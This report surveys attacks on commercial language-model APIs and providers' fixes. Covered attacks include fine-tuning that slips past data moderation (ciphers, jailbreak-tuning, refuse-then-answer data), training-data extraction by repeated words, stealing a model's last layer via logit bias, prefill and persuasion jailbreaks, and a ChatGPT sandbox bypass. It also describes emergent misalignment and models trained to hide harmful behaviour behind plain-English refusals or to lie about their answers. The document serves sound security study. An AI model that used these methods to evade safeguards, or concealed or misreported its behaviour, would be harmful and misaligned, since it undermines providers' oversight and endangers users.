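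A finished model can fail a safety test even when the customer's data is harmless, because fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model unsafe, as happened with Alpaca and Dolly. That doesn't seem to explain the GPT-4.1 mini complaint. The customer had previously trained a model on the same data with the same settings, and it had passed. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had released an update to stop the problem from recurring, which suggests that the test was at fault.

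Without such tests, customers may not learn that they have weakened a model's safeguards, as Stanford's institute for human-centred AI noted in a policy brief on the October study (Stanford HAI, 2024). The study described a hypothetical company that fine-tunes a chatbot for high school students and relies on the original safety training without checking whether it still worked. It was unclear under existing law who, if anyone, would be liable for any harm.

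The 2024 experiments suggest that a provider could prevent much of this accidental damage without rejecting the training data. Training Llama 2 to summarize conversations raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. When the researchers limited how much training could change the opening tokens of its responses, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarize almost as well. Gemma's rate hardly changed with or without the limit, so some models may not need it.

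### The end of self-serve fine-tuning at OpenAI

OpenAI is now withdrawing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never used fine-tuning lost access to it on May 7, 2026. On July 2, OpenAI also stopped organizations from starting new training jobs if they had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

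This interface change will prevent these attacks more completely than any filter could, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI was responding to them. The change began more than two years after the papers appeared, and OpenAI gives no reason for it. One customer in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a forum thread about the announcement, guessed that the company wanted to save money.

Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models. On October 23, 2026, OpenAI is scheduled to shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the two models whose safety training researchers removed in 2023.

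## Fine-tuning attacks that pass data moderation, 2024 to 2026

By the end of 2023, OpenAI's filter rejected openly harmful training files for GPT-4. Researchers then built files that passed such filters, and by 2025 they had used these files to remove most refusals from models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune. Some of the files contained no example that was harmful on its own.

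### Why checking examples one by one can fail

A *pointwise* filter judges each training example separately, so it can miss harm that comes from a pattern across examples. Suppose a chatbot must keep the endings of mystery novels secret, and the culprit is always the butler or the gardener. A customer uploads several hundred polite refusals to discuss these endings, which begin with "Sorry" if the butler did it and "Apologies" if the gardener did. Each refusal is what the developer wants, but together they teach the chatbot to reveal the culprit through its choice of apology.

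Harmless examples can also teach a habit that becomes harmful when the model applies it to other requests. The identity-shifting data of 2023 worked this way.

Another weakness of filters is that providers must accept some flagged examples. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *No, of course I can!* that OpenAI's Moderation API flagged 9.8% of an ordinary public dataset. A provider that rejected any file with a flagged example would turn away many honest customers. OpenAI's documentation in early 2025 accordingly said that it rejected files with "too many" violations, which leaves room for an attacker to hide a few harmful examples among thousands of harmless ones.

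### Training GPT-4 to use a secret code

Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, hid harmful training data in a cipher. OpenAI's red-teaming program gave them early access to GPT-4 fine-tuning. They used 20,000 harmless examples to teach GPT-4 an unfamiliar cipher. They then trained it on answers to 317 harmful requests, all in the cipher, and added plain-English refusals so that the model would still behave well with anyone who didn't use the cipher.

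The trained model complied with 99.4% of AdvBench's 520 harmful instructions when they were encoded, and with none in plain English. OpenAI's filter accepted the training data. When the researchers submitted the harmful part unencoded, the filter flagged 99% of it and OpenAI rejected the job. Checking the model's answers would not have helped much, because an ordinary GPT-4 flagged only 4.2% of them while they were still encoded.

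The refusals hid the damage from safety tests. Without the refusals, the model gave harmful answers to 7.7% of plain-English requests, which a provider might have noticed.

GPT-4 was less capable when it used encoded text, though it still beat Llama 2 on a question-answering test. GPT-3.5 barely learned the cipher. Halawi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning attacks would grow more powerful as models improved, since better models can learn more elaborate codes.

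But better models can also break codes. GPT-4 couldn't decipher either of the two codes in the study, even with 25 examples. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could decode both and recognize the content as harmful. A provider that checks training data with its best current model would therefore have a decent chance of catching this version of the attack.

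Halawi and colleagues gave OpenAI more than 90 days' notice before publishing their attack in June 2024. At the time, only trusted commercial partners could fine-tune GPT-4, so outsiders couldn't repeat the attack. The researchers suggested keeping limits like this for models far more capable than the open alternatives. They didn't say that OpenAI had imposed the limit because of their findings.

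In August 2024 OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o, a newer model, to developers on every paid tier. In its launch post, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI said it ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them. It was therefore testing finished models by that month at the latest. However, tests written in plain English would miss a model that refuses every harmful request in plain English but answers such requests in another form.

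### Jailbreaks inside the training data

In 2024, researchers at FAR.AI found a simpler way to get past the filters and called it *jailbreak-tuning*. The attacker adds a jailbreak to the harmful requests in the training file, then uses the same jailbreak when prompting the fine-tuned model. Training makes the model unusually susceptible to that one jailbreak.

One researcher thought of the attack in a morning and carried it out on GPT-4o in an afternoon, according to *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024). Bowen, Murphy and colleagues also tested how 23 models responded to small amounts of harmful training data (*GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, 2024). Larger models were generally more vulnerable, but Google's Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend.

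Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) extended the attack in *Jailbreak-Tuning* to the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune. Most of their training files contained 100 harmful examples, about 2% of the total. A typical job on a closed model cost $50 and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

The results are scores on StrongREJECT, a test by Souly and colleagues that rates answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as possible). GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after fine-tuning on plain harmful examples. Adding a harmless instruction about writing style to those examples, and later to the test requests, raised the score to at least 0.7. Fine-tuning with jailbreaks that appealed to the model's helpfulness produced the highest scores, close to 1 on models from all three companies. Several strong jailbreaks used only as prompts scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash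 and below 0.5 on the other models.

The researchers don't claim to know why a style instruction makes such a difference. A distinctive cue may let the model learn from very few examples when to comply. They also found that jailbreaks that worked better as prompts tended to work better in training, though they had few strong prompts to compare.

The StrongREJECT score measures how specific and convincing an answer is, but not whether it is correct. However, jailbreak-tuning left three of the four OpenAI models about as accurate as before on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, so the answers probably didn't get much worse.

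Filters made some difference because they forced attackers to dilute their harmful examples with harmless data. OpenAI and Amazon, which hosts fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, both screened training data. Amazon's filter rejected the harmless book passages that the researchers had planned to use as padding, but it accepted the harmful examples once they were mixed with different padding. Google's Vertex AI service had no such filter, so the researchers could train Gemini on nothing but harmful examples. Compared with the 2% mixture, this raised harmfulness by about 50 percentage points on Gemini 1.5 Flash but only 10 to 20 on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash.

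The attack also kept working after it was published. FAR.AI had described jailbreak-tuning of GPT-4o months before GPT-4.1 came out in 2025, but removing GPT-4.1's safeguards took ten minutes of an engineer's time and less than an hour overall.

### A model that refuses and then answers

Kazdan and colleagues trained models using only data that looked harmless. Each example paired an ordinary request with a reply that declined it on safety grounds and then answered it anyway. Models trained this way learn to keep answering after a refusal.

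Most earlier attacks with harmless data worked by making an agreeable opening more likely. The chance of a harmful answer is

P(harm) = P(refusal) × P(harm | refusal) + P(no refusal) × P(harm | no refusal).

Earlier attacks made the model less likely to refuse, while this one made it more likely to produce harmful content after an initial refusal. The researchers measured both effects on Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, by forcing its replies to begin with or without a refusal.

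| Training data | Starts with a refusal | Harmful after a refusal | Harmful without one | Harmful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87% | 8.7% |
| Answers with agreeable openings | 13% | 3% | 86.3% | 56% |
| Identity-shifting examples | 17.3% | 5% | 87.3% | 73% |
| Refusals followed by answers | 85.7% | 65% | 87.3% | 56% |

The formula is only approximate. In the last row, for example, it gives 68%, but the measured total is 56%, perhaps because a forced refusal differs from one the model writes itself. Still, the third column clearly separates this attack from the other two.

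The difference matters for defenses that protect the opening of a reply, like the one Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024. Kazdan and colleagues tested a related defense, in which the original model writes the first 15 tokens and the fine-tuned model writes the rest. It cut the success rates of the two older attacks to 10–17% on open models, but the new attack still succeeded 29–60% of the time. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, also did worse against the new attack than against the others, probably because the refusal at the start made the reply look safe.

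The researchers then trained two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, on 1,000 examples each, for about $85. They tested the models on 300 harmful requests and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose from 8.6% to 57%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 1.3% to 72%.

Kazdan and colleagues say OpenAI paid them a bug bounty for the report, though the payment doesn't reveal what, if anything, the company changed.

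Their tests also suggest that OpenAI had strengthened its defenses since 2023. OpenAI blocked openly harmful data, and identity-shifting examples left GPT-4o with a harmful-answer rate of 1.3%, lower than before fine-tuning. The same kind of data had removed most of GPT-3.5's refusals in 2023. The two experiments used different models and amounts of training, so they don't measure the improvement precisely. Kazdan and colleagues guessed that OpenAI moderated fine-tuned models more strictly than ordinary ones, which may have stopped several published attacks but not a new one.

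### The limits of judging one example at a time

Davies and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, argued that no pointwise filter, meaning one that checks each sample separately, can stop fine-tuning attacks.

Their argument assumes that providers allow some requests containing harmful text if the task itself is harmless. OpenAI's published rules for its models, for example, permit translating, summarizing or classifying such text. The argument also assumes that a model can give several ordinary replies to such a request, and that the same choices are available whatever the harmful text says.

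An attacker can assign a secret meaning to each of several ordinary replies and train the model to give the one whose meaning answers the attacker's question. With m possible replies, each can carry up to log₂ m bits. Four replies are enough to answer a multiple-choice question with four options. Each exchange, during training and afterwards, could have come from an honest customer using the original model, so a filter that sees one exchange at a time can block the attack only by blocking honest customers too.

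The researchers tried two versions of the attack on GPT-4o, one using slight differences in wording and the other a choice among harmless items. They trained the model on 345 multiple-choice questions about homemade bombs and copyright violation, each repeated three times with the options shuffled. OpenAI's filter accepted the data. They tested the model on new questions and added two monitors of their own to check for rule violations and anything suspicious. For comparison, they also ran both of Halawi and colleagues' attacks. The table gives the share of questions the model answered correctly without being blocked.

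| Attack | Bombs, no monitor | Bombs, both monitors | Copyright, no monitor | Copyright, both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 62.3% | 16.4% | 100% | 28.2% |
| Message hidden in lines of verse | 90.2% | 34.4% | 94.9% | 23.1% |
| Choice of wording | 98.4% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Choice of harmless item | 98.4% | 82.0% | 100% | 87.2% |

The monitors caught most of the older attacks because coded text looks odd, but they rarely caught the new ones.

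A provider could try to make the first assumption false by banning harmful text from training data. Davies and colleagues tested this by training a model only on harmless general-knowledge questions, and it still applied the code to harmful questions. It answered 78.7% of the bomb questions correctly while getting past both monitors. The provider would also have to ban harmful text from later requests, which would rule out honest uses such as content moderation. Such a ban might be acceptable in a narrow field such as biological weapons, but it would be hard to justify across all the subjects that usage policies cover.

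The second assumption is harder to remove. A provider could have an unmodified model reword every reply, which would erase a code based on phrasing but not one based on which harmless item the model names. Rewording would also spoil the tone and style that many customers pay for.

The argument is convincing within its scope, but it demonstrates only a limited danger. Each multiple-choice answer carries only two bits, and the attacker needs to know the answers to similar questions to build the training data. The researchers describe how a model might spell out longer answers letter by letter, but they didn't test this, and they don't consider their attack the most practical one. The test also used questions whose answers several models had already agreed on, so it provides little evidence about harder material.

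More importantly, the argument doesn't apply to defenses that examine many examples together. In the novel example, anyone who sorted the refusals by culprit would notice the pattern. Davies and colleagues made these patterns harder to spot by giving each answer up to nine possible phrasings, which GPT-4o mini learned with little loss of accuracy, but they didn't test a monitor designed to find the patterns. The paper's listed title is now *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, which describes the result more accurately.

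### Emergent misalignment and OpenAI's follow-up

Fine-tuning can also cause broad harm when nobody is trying to remove a model's refusals. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, for example by giving malicious advice. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the examples mattered more than the code itself.

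A data filter that looks for violence or hate is unlikely to flag flawed code. Safety tests can also miss the resulting misbehavior if they don't include what triggers it. Betley and colleagues found that a model could learn to misbehave only when a request contained a particular trigger, and Murphy and colleagues cite Betley's results as evidence that a trigger can make the misbehavior much worse.

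Building on Betley and colleagues' discovery, OpenAI researchers published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* in June 2025. They found patterns in the model's activations that corresponded to a misaligned persona. Strengthening the main pattern made the model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehavior. A small amount of further training on harmless examples also largely restored the model's normal behavior.

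The paper is unusually clear evidence that an outside finding shaped a developer's research. It suggests that a provider could monitor a customer's model for the persona and retrain the model if it appeared. The paper doesn't announce that OpenAI has added this to its fine-tuning service.

Outside researchers are still working out when the effect occurs. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misbehavior was broad, but that some test questions produced it much more than others. A short list of safety questions could therefore easily miss the problem. A model's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would lead to misbehavior. If that proves reliable, providers could use it to choose better safety questions.

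### Checks beyond the training file

OpenAI tests each model after fine-tuning in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm, propaganda and advice on illegal acts, according to its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. These tests should work best against accidental damage and crude attacks. A model that misbehaves only in code, or only after a trigger, can still pass if the tests don't include code or the trigger.

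An auditing agent like the one Egler, Schulman and Carlini built can look for these hidden conditions by comparing many training examples, guessing what they teach, and questioning the finished model to test the guess. Davies and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to such an agent, because it isn't a pointwise filter. But the attacker may have added thousands of irrelevant examples to hide the pattern, so a thorough audit could be slow and expensive.

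Halawi and colleagues tested another check, asking the fine-tuned model to judge its own coded answers. The model flagged 99.2% of them as harmful, compared with 4.2% for the ordinary GPT-4. However, an attacker could also train the model to lie about whether its answers are harmful.

A provider can instead vet its customers or limit which models they can train. Murphy and colleagues recommend testing a model before offering it for fine-tuning, on the assumption that its safeguards will fail completely. The test then mainly measures how much harm the model could do without them. Keeping the most capable models out of the fine-tuning service limits that harm even if every filter fails, but honest customers then can't fine-tune the best models.

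### Fine-tuning access in late 2026

OpenAI in effect limits fine-tuning to older models, though apparently not for safety. Its model optimization guide lists models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families for customers to train on examples. These are much older than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI recommends as the replacement for several retiring models. The company won't add newer models before the service closes to new training jobs in January 2027, according to *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026).

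OpenAI's public timetable doesn't explain the closure, but the company gave reasons in an email to developers. In the passage Sawers quotes, OpenAI says newer models follow instructions much better, prompting is now "cheaper and faster", and fewer customers need fine-tuning. The passage mentions no safety concern. The best-supported explanation is therefore commercial, though OpenAI may have had other reasons it didn't disclose.

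The closure won't end fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, because Microsoft sells it too. Under Microsoft's published schedule, customers can fine-tune GPT-4.1 until the company retires the base model, and can use the fine-tuned models for another year. Fine-tuning of GPT-4o could stop as early as the end of September 2026, and the fine-tuned models retire in March 2027.

Google and Anthropic hadn't followed OpenAI as of May 2026. Sawers, writing for Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, reported that businesses could still fine-tune Gemini through Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. He didn't say which models were available or how the companies screened customers' data. In Murphy and colleagues' 2025 tests, the strongest Claude model open to fine-tuning was Claude 3 Haiku, and Vertex AI offered Gemini 2.0 Flash without screening the training data.

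People can also avoid moderation by fine-tuning an open model, since no provider can reject the training file. For *Illusory Safety* (2025), FAR.AI trained an open DeepSeek model on 1,500 harmful examples and 1,500 harmless ones.

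## Leaks closed by changing the interface, from late 2023

Besides withdrawing whole services, as OpenAI is doing with fine-tuning, developers have restricted smaller API features, in some cases because outsiders showed how to abuse them. Restricting a feature works well against an attack that depends on it, but helps much less when a model has memorized private or copyrighted text, because that text can appear in an ordinary answer.

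### Training data from ChatGPT

In July 2023, Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind was working on an unrelated attack when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved oddly if a prompt repeated the word "poem". According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, he and his colleagues took almost three weeks to realize that some of the odd output matched long passages in The Pile, a public collection of text for training models.

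The attack was a prompt telling ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. ChatGPT typically did so several hundred times, then drifted into unrelated text, much of it nonsense. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, called this drift *divergence* and showed that a small part of the text was copied word for word from training data. They recovered more than 10,000 different passages from GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200. The peer-reviewed version gives a total of 27,171 for the same price. They also checked 15,000 outputs for details such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found memorized personal information in 16.9% of them.

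Because OpenAI keeps its training data secret, the researchers checked the passages against a nine-terabyte index of four public collections of web text, counting only output that matched at least 50 tokens in a row. They chose 50 because news articles newer than one of these collections shared no more than 25 tokens in a row with it, apart from direct quotations, and they doubled that length to rule out coincidence. The check misses many passages that are on the web. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, but only 70 were in their index.

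A developer who ran ordinary tests on only the finished chatbot would have thought it had memorized very little, because chat training had hidden the memorized text without removing it. When the researchers used random snippets of web text as prompts, only 0.02% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's output tokens belonged to copied passages, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without conversational training. They then took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and gave both models all but the last 50 tokens of each. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 3.5% of the passages exactly, and the related model completed 75%.

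Nobody knows exactly why repetition works. The researchers' best guess is that a long run of one token affects the model much like the marker that separates documents in its training data, so the model starts a new document.

### What OpenAI blocked

The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on August 30, 2023, and published on November 28, after the usual 90-day disclosure period. OpenAI's first visible response was a filter for repeated words. The researchers had warned that this kind of patch would stop the exploit without fixing the underlying vulnerability.

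The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes a reporter's test of the attack on GPT-3.5 around the time of publication. Through OpenAI's API, the model repeated the word endlessly without leaking anything. Through Microsoft's Azure service, it still drifted into random text, though the reporter couldn't confirm that any of it was training data.

In December, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT had begun flagging requests to repeat words forever as violations of its terms and content policy. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* described the same warning, but noted that OpenAI's terms didn't explicitly prohibit these requests. OpenAI therefore seems to have added a filter rather than changed its rules.

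Nasr and colleagues had mistakenly reported that only single-token words caused divergence, and OpenAI's filter blocked only repeated single tokens. In January 2024, the Dropbox engineers Breitenbach and Wood (2024) found in *Bye Bye Bye* that repeating certain two-token strings also caused divergence. They got GPT-3.5 to recite part of a software manual and GPT-4 to produce a passage from the Book of Genesis.

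The engineers' evidence is weaker than the original study's. The longest exact match with the manual was 43 tokens, which the 50-token rule would have excluded, and a famous Bible passage isn't sensitive. But four nearly identical sentences from the manual are hard to explain by chance, and OpenAI confirmed the vulnerability. They reported it on January 24, and by January 29 OpenAI was blocking repeated multi-token strings too.

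The dates and OpenAI's confirmation make this one of the clearer cases of an outside report causing a change. The change still worked by blocking prompts, but it blocked a wider range of them than before.

### Other ways to recover memorized text

Nasr and colleagues' second attack used OpenAI's fine-tuning API. They trained ChatGPT to continue text instead of holding a conversation, then gave it the beginning of a document. The strongest version recovered training data in more than 23% of attempts. It could also target a particular news article or book, while the repeated-word attack gave no control over which text came out. The researchers considered the fine-tuning attack harder to patch without major changes to fine-tuning APIs.

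*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) applied a similar idea to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers fine-tuned each model on some of an author's books and tested whether it would recite others by the same author, using 81 test books. They report that fine-tuning led the models to recite text word for word, although they otherwise refuse to produce long excerpts when asked directly. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) stresses that the models had memorized this text during their original training. Screening the customer's fine-tuning file for the recovered passages therefore wouldn't find them.

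Extracting a book doesn't always require fine-tuning. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four chatbots the opening of a book and asked them to continue it exactly, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers repeatedly sent the instruction with random changes to its spelling, capitals and word order until one version worked. The table shows the results of one run per model for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

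| Model | Altered prompts needed | Share of the book recovered nearly word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

This book is an extreme case. Although the researchers mostly chose books that an open Llama model had memorized heavily, most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of the text. They also used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a ranking.

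They told the four companies in September 2025, and all but xAI acknowledged the report. When the 90 days ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems. By then Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat app, but companies regularly retire old models, so this is weak evidence that it was responding to the report. More than two years after the first report to OpenAI, outsiders could still recover memorized text from leading chatbots, using prompts quite unlike the original exploit.

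### Stealing one layer of a model

Another kind of leak came from the numbers some APIs returned with each answer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used these numbers to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models exactly, apart from an unavoidable ambiguity.

Before a model chooses its next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer is a table of weights, W, which turns this list into a score for each token in the vocabulary:

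scores = W × hidden state.

GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while h, the size of a model's hidden state, is typically a few thousand. The scores all depend on the same h numbers, so they can't all vary independently.

Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, and a hidden state of two numbers. The attacker sends three prompts and sees only the scores.

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | A | B | C | D |
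|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The score for C always equals A + B, and the score for D always equals 2A − B. The third row is twice the first plus the second, and every new row will also be a combination of the first two, however many prompts the attacker sends. The four scores lie in a two-dimensional subspace, so the attacker can infer that the hidden state has two numbers.

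On a real model, the attacker collects scores for more than h prompts and counts the independent rows. Rounding errors keep rows from being exact combinations of one another, so the researchers used singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction. On an open model with h = 2,048, these values dropped sharply very close to the 2,048th.

The same calculation recovers W, but only up to an unknown h × h matrix. Rewriting every hidden state in different coordinates and adjusting W to match would give identical scores, so an attacker can't tell from the scores which version the developer uses.

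OpenAI's API didn't return all the scores. It gave log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a *logit bias*, a number that raises or lowers a chosen token's score. The researchers raised four tokens at a time until they appeared in the top five beside a reference token, then subtracted the bias:

true score gap = (token's log-probability − reference's log-probability) − bias.

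If a token scores 7 above the reference after a boost of 10, its true score is 3 below the reference. The attacker can repeat this for as many tokens as the calculation requires.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
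| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed that the sizes were correct, but asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. The practical damage was small, because one layer is a tiny part of a model and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the next one. But companies had treated even the sizes of their models as secrets, and the attack could find the size of the smaller models for a dollar or two.

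Carlini and colleagues say that OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Their paper doesn't specify the changes, but it says a provider could remove logit bias, let customers ban tokens but not boost them, or refuse requests that use logit bias and log-probabilities together. Removing log-probabilities alone would not be enough, since the researchers could still infer the scores from which token ranked highest, although this took 3.7 queries per score instead of a quarter of a query.

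These interface changes also limit honest customers, since some use logit bias to control a model's output. The hidden state is still smaller than the vocabulary, but an attacker can exploit this only if the API reveals enough about the scores. A provider can therefore close this leak without retraining the model, although the researchers warned that other settings, such as temperature, might reveal similar information.

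### Writing the start of the model's answer

Some APIs let customers write the first words of the model's reply, a feature called prefill. A developer might supply an opening bracket so that the model produces structured data, or the start of a translation so that it skips the pleasantries. An attacker can instead supply an opening that agrees to a harmful request. GCG needs thousands of calculations to find a suffix that makes such an opening likely, but with prefill the attacker can type the opening directly. If safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues argued, prefill bypasses most of its effect.

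In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko and colleagues used prefill to jailbreak Claude models. Anthropic's API supported prefill at the time, so the attack needed no access to the weights.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) showed in *Sockpuppetting* that prefill attacks on open models take little skill. Trying three simple openings per request succeeded on 22% of requests with Gemma-7B, 90% with Llama-3.1-8B and 99% with Qwen3-8B. They use "sockpuppetting" for a hybrid attack that places an optimized suffix inside the model's own reply, while others use it for plain prefill.

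Kien Do of the security company Trend Micro used the word in its plain sense when he tested commercial services in 2026. He made 420 attempts per model to obtain malicious code or the model's hidden system prompt. The table shows some of his results.

| Model | Service | Prefill accepted | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | Yes | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Google Vertex AI | Yes | 8.3% |
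| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | Yes | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Google Vertex AI | No | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Amazon Bedrock | No | 0% |

The zeros reflect how the services handled requests, not how well the models resisted them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 90% of requests when Dotsinski and Eustratiadis wrote the opening of its reply, but Bedrock rejected Do's requests before they reached the model. The other figures are hard to interpret. Many of the successful attempts combined prefill with an invented earlier conversation, and one of the "malicious" programs Do published only displays a harmless alert. Trend Micro also sells the scanner that ran the tests.

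Anthropic has removed prefill from its newer models. According to Do, Anthropic's migration guide warns that requests to Claude 4.6 models return an error if they include a prefilled reply, and recommends other ways to control the format. *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a customer report by cormierjohn, shows the same error for Claude Opus 4.7 on Databricks, another company's platform. Older Claude models kept prefill, so the change protected only customers who upgraded.

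OpenAI had declined to offer prefill in its main API, so it never had to remove it. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Do told developers that prefill was useful but "gets around some of our policy/safety training". This is unusually direct evidence that safety influenced a decision about a feature. Anthropic's reasons are less clear because its advice, as Do describes it, covers only the replacements for prefill. Google's Vertex AI accepted prefill for Gemini but not for Claude Opus 4.6. Bedrock is listed by Do as blocking it, though he tested only two models there.

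Anthropic has since restricted another way of tampering with a conversation. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that the API checks whether a customer has changed anything before one of the model's thinking blocks, the reasoning it produces before an answer. Accounts created since August 31, 2026 get an error by default if they send back a thinking block after such a change. Anthropic's release notes describe a similar check for Claude Fable 5.1. These checks, which are separate from the rule on prefill, make it harder to pass off an edited history as the original.

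Removing prefill annoyed legitimate customers. The developer ProAndMax, in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, complained that Anthropic gave no transition period, and wrote a tool that turns each prefill into an instruction about how to begin. These instructions may work nearly as well as prefills for formatting, but they are much less useful to attackers because Claude can refuse to follow them, whereas it can't remove words already in its reply.

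No provider can impose this restriction on someone who runs an open model. In an example from *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026), researchers inserted fake reasoning into DeepSeek V4 Flash before asking for a phishing email. The model refused, but it wrote the email when they added an agreeable opening to the same reasoning. Do mentions research suggesting that some newer models, especially Claude Opus 4.5, can detect a forged opening. Training models to do this reliably would also protect them on services that still allow prefill.

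### A software bug in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

In 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point twice found flaws in the ordinary software around ChatGPT's model. The first flaw let a single malicious prompt send a user's messages and files to an outsider without the user's knowledge. OpenAI fixed it on February 20, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive information. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for business customers in February, and the company extended it to personal accounts in June. The setting limits ChatGPT's external connections, so that instructions hidden in a document or web page can't easily make ChatGPT send private data to an attacker. *OpenAI Help* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that Lockdown Mode doesn't stop such instructions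 from reaching the model or affecting its answers.

Check Point got around it through the previews ChatGPT shows of web pages it has written. OpenAI ran these previews in a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited permissions, and intercepted direct attempts to open new windows. But the sandbox allowed popups and let them escape its restrictions. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the researchers created another frame inside the preview, where the popup functions still worked normally. An attacker could have used this to steal data or show a fake login page. Check Point told OpenAI, which blocked the bypass on its servers, so users didn't have to install anything.

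OpenAI could do this because a sandbox permission is an explicit rule in a program. An engineer can find the rule, change it for everyone at once, and test whether popups still escape the sandbox. A model has no such rule for reciting a memorized book or continuing a reply that begins by agreeing. These behaviours come from billions of weights that also produce its useful answers, so retraining may weaken one behaviour while damaging another. Nobody can test every prompt that might bring back the first.

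## Persuasion and other plain-language jailbreaks, from January 2024

A plausible argument in plain English can get past a chatbot's refusals, without a special API feature or a strange string of tokens. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) rewrote harmful requests using techniques that people use to persuade each other. Within ten rounds of attempts, they got harmful answers to at least 92% of their test requests from Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A Reddit user had already shared one such trick, the "grandma exploit", in which an emotional appeal got a chatbot to give a bomb recipe.

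### Forty persuasion techniques

The researchers listed 40 techniques from psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. They range from respectable ones, such as giving evidence or citing an expert, to disreputable ones, such as threats and false promises. Unlike DAN, they don't require a fictional character. For example, if a chatbot must keep the ending of a mystery novel secret, a user might try to get it by claiming to be a librarian who has to warn anxious readers about upsetting scenes.

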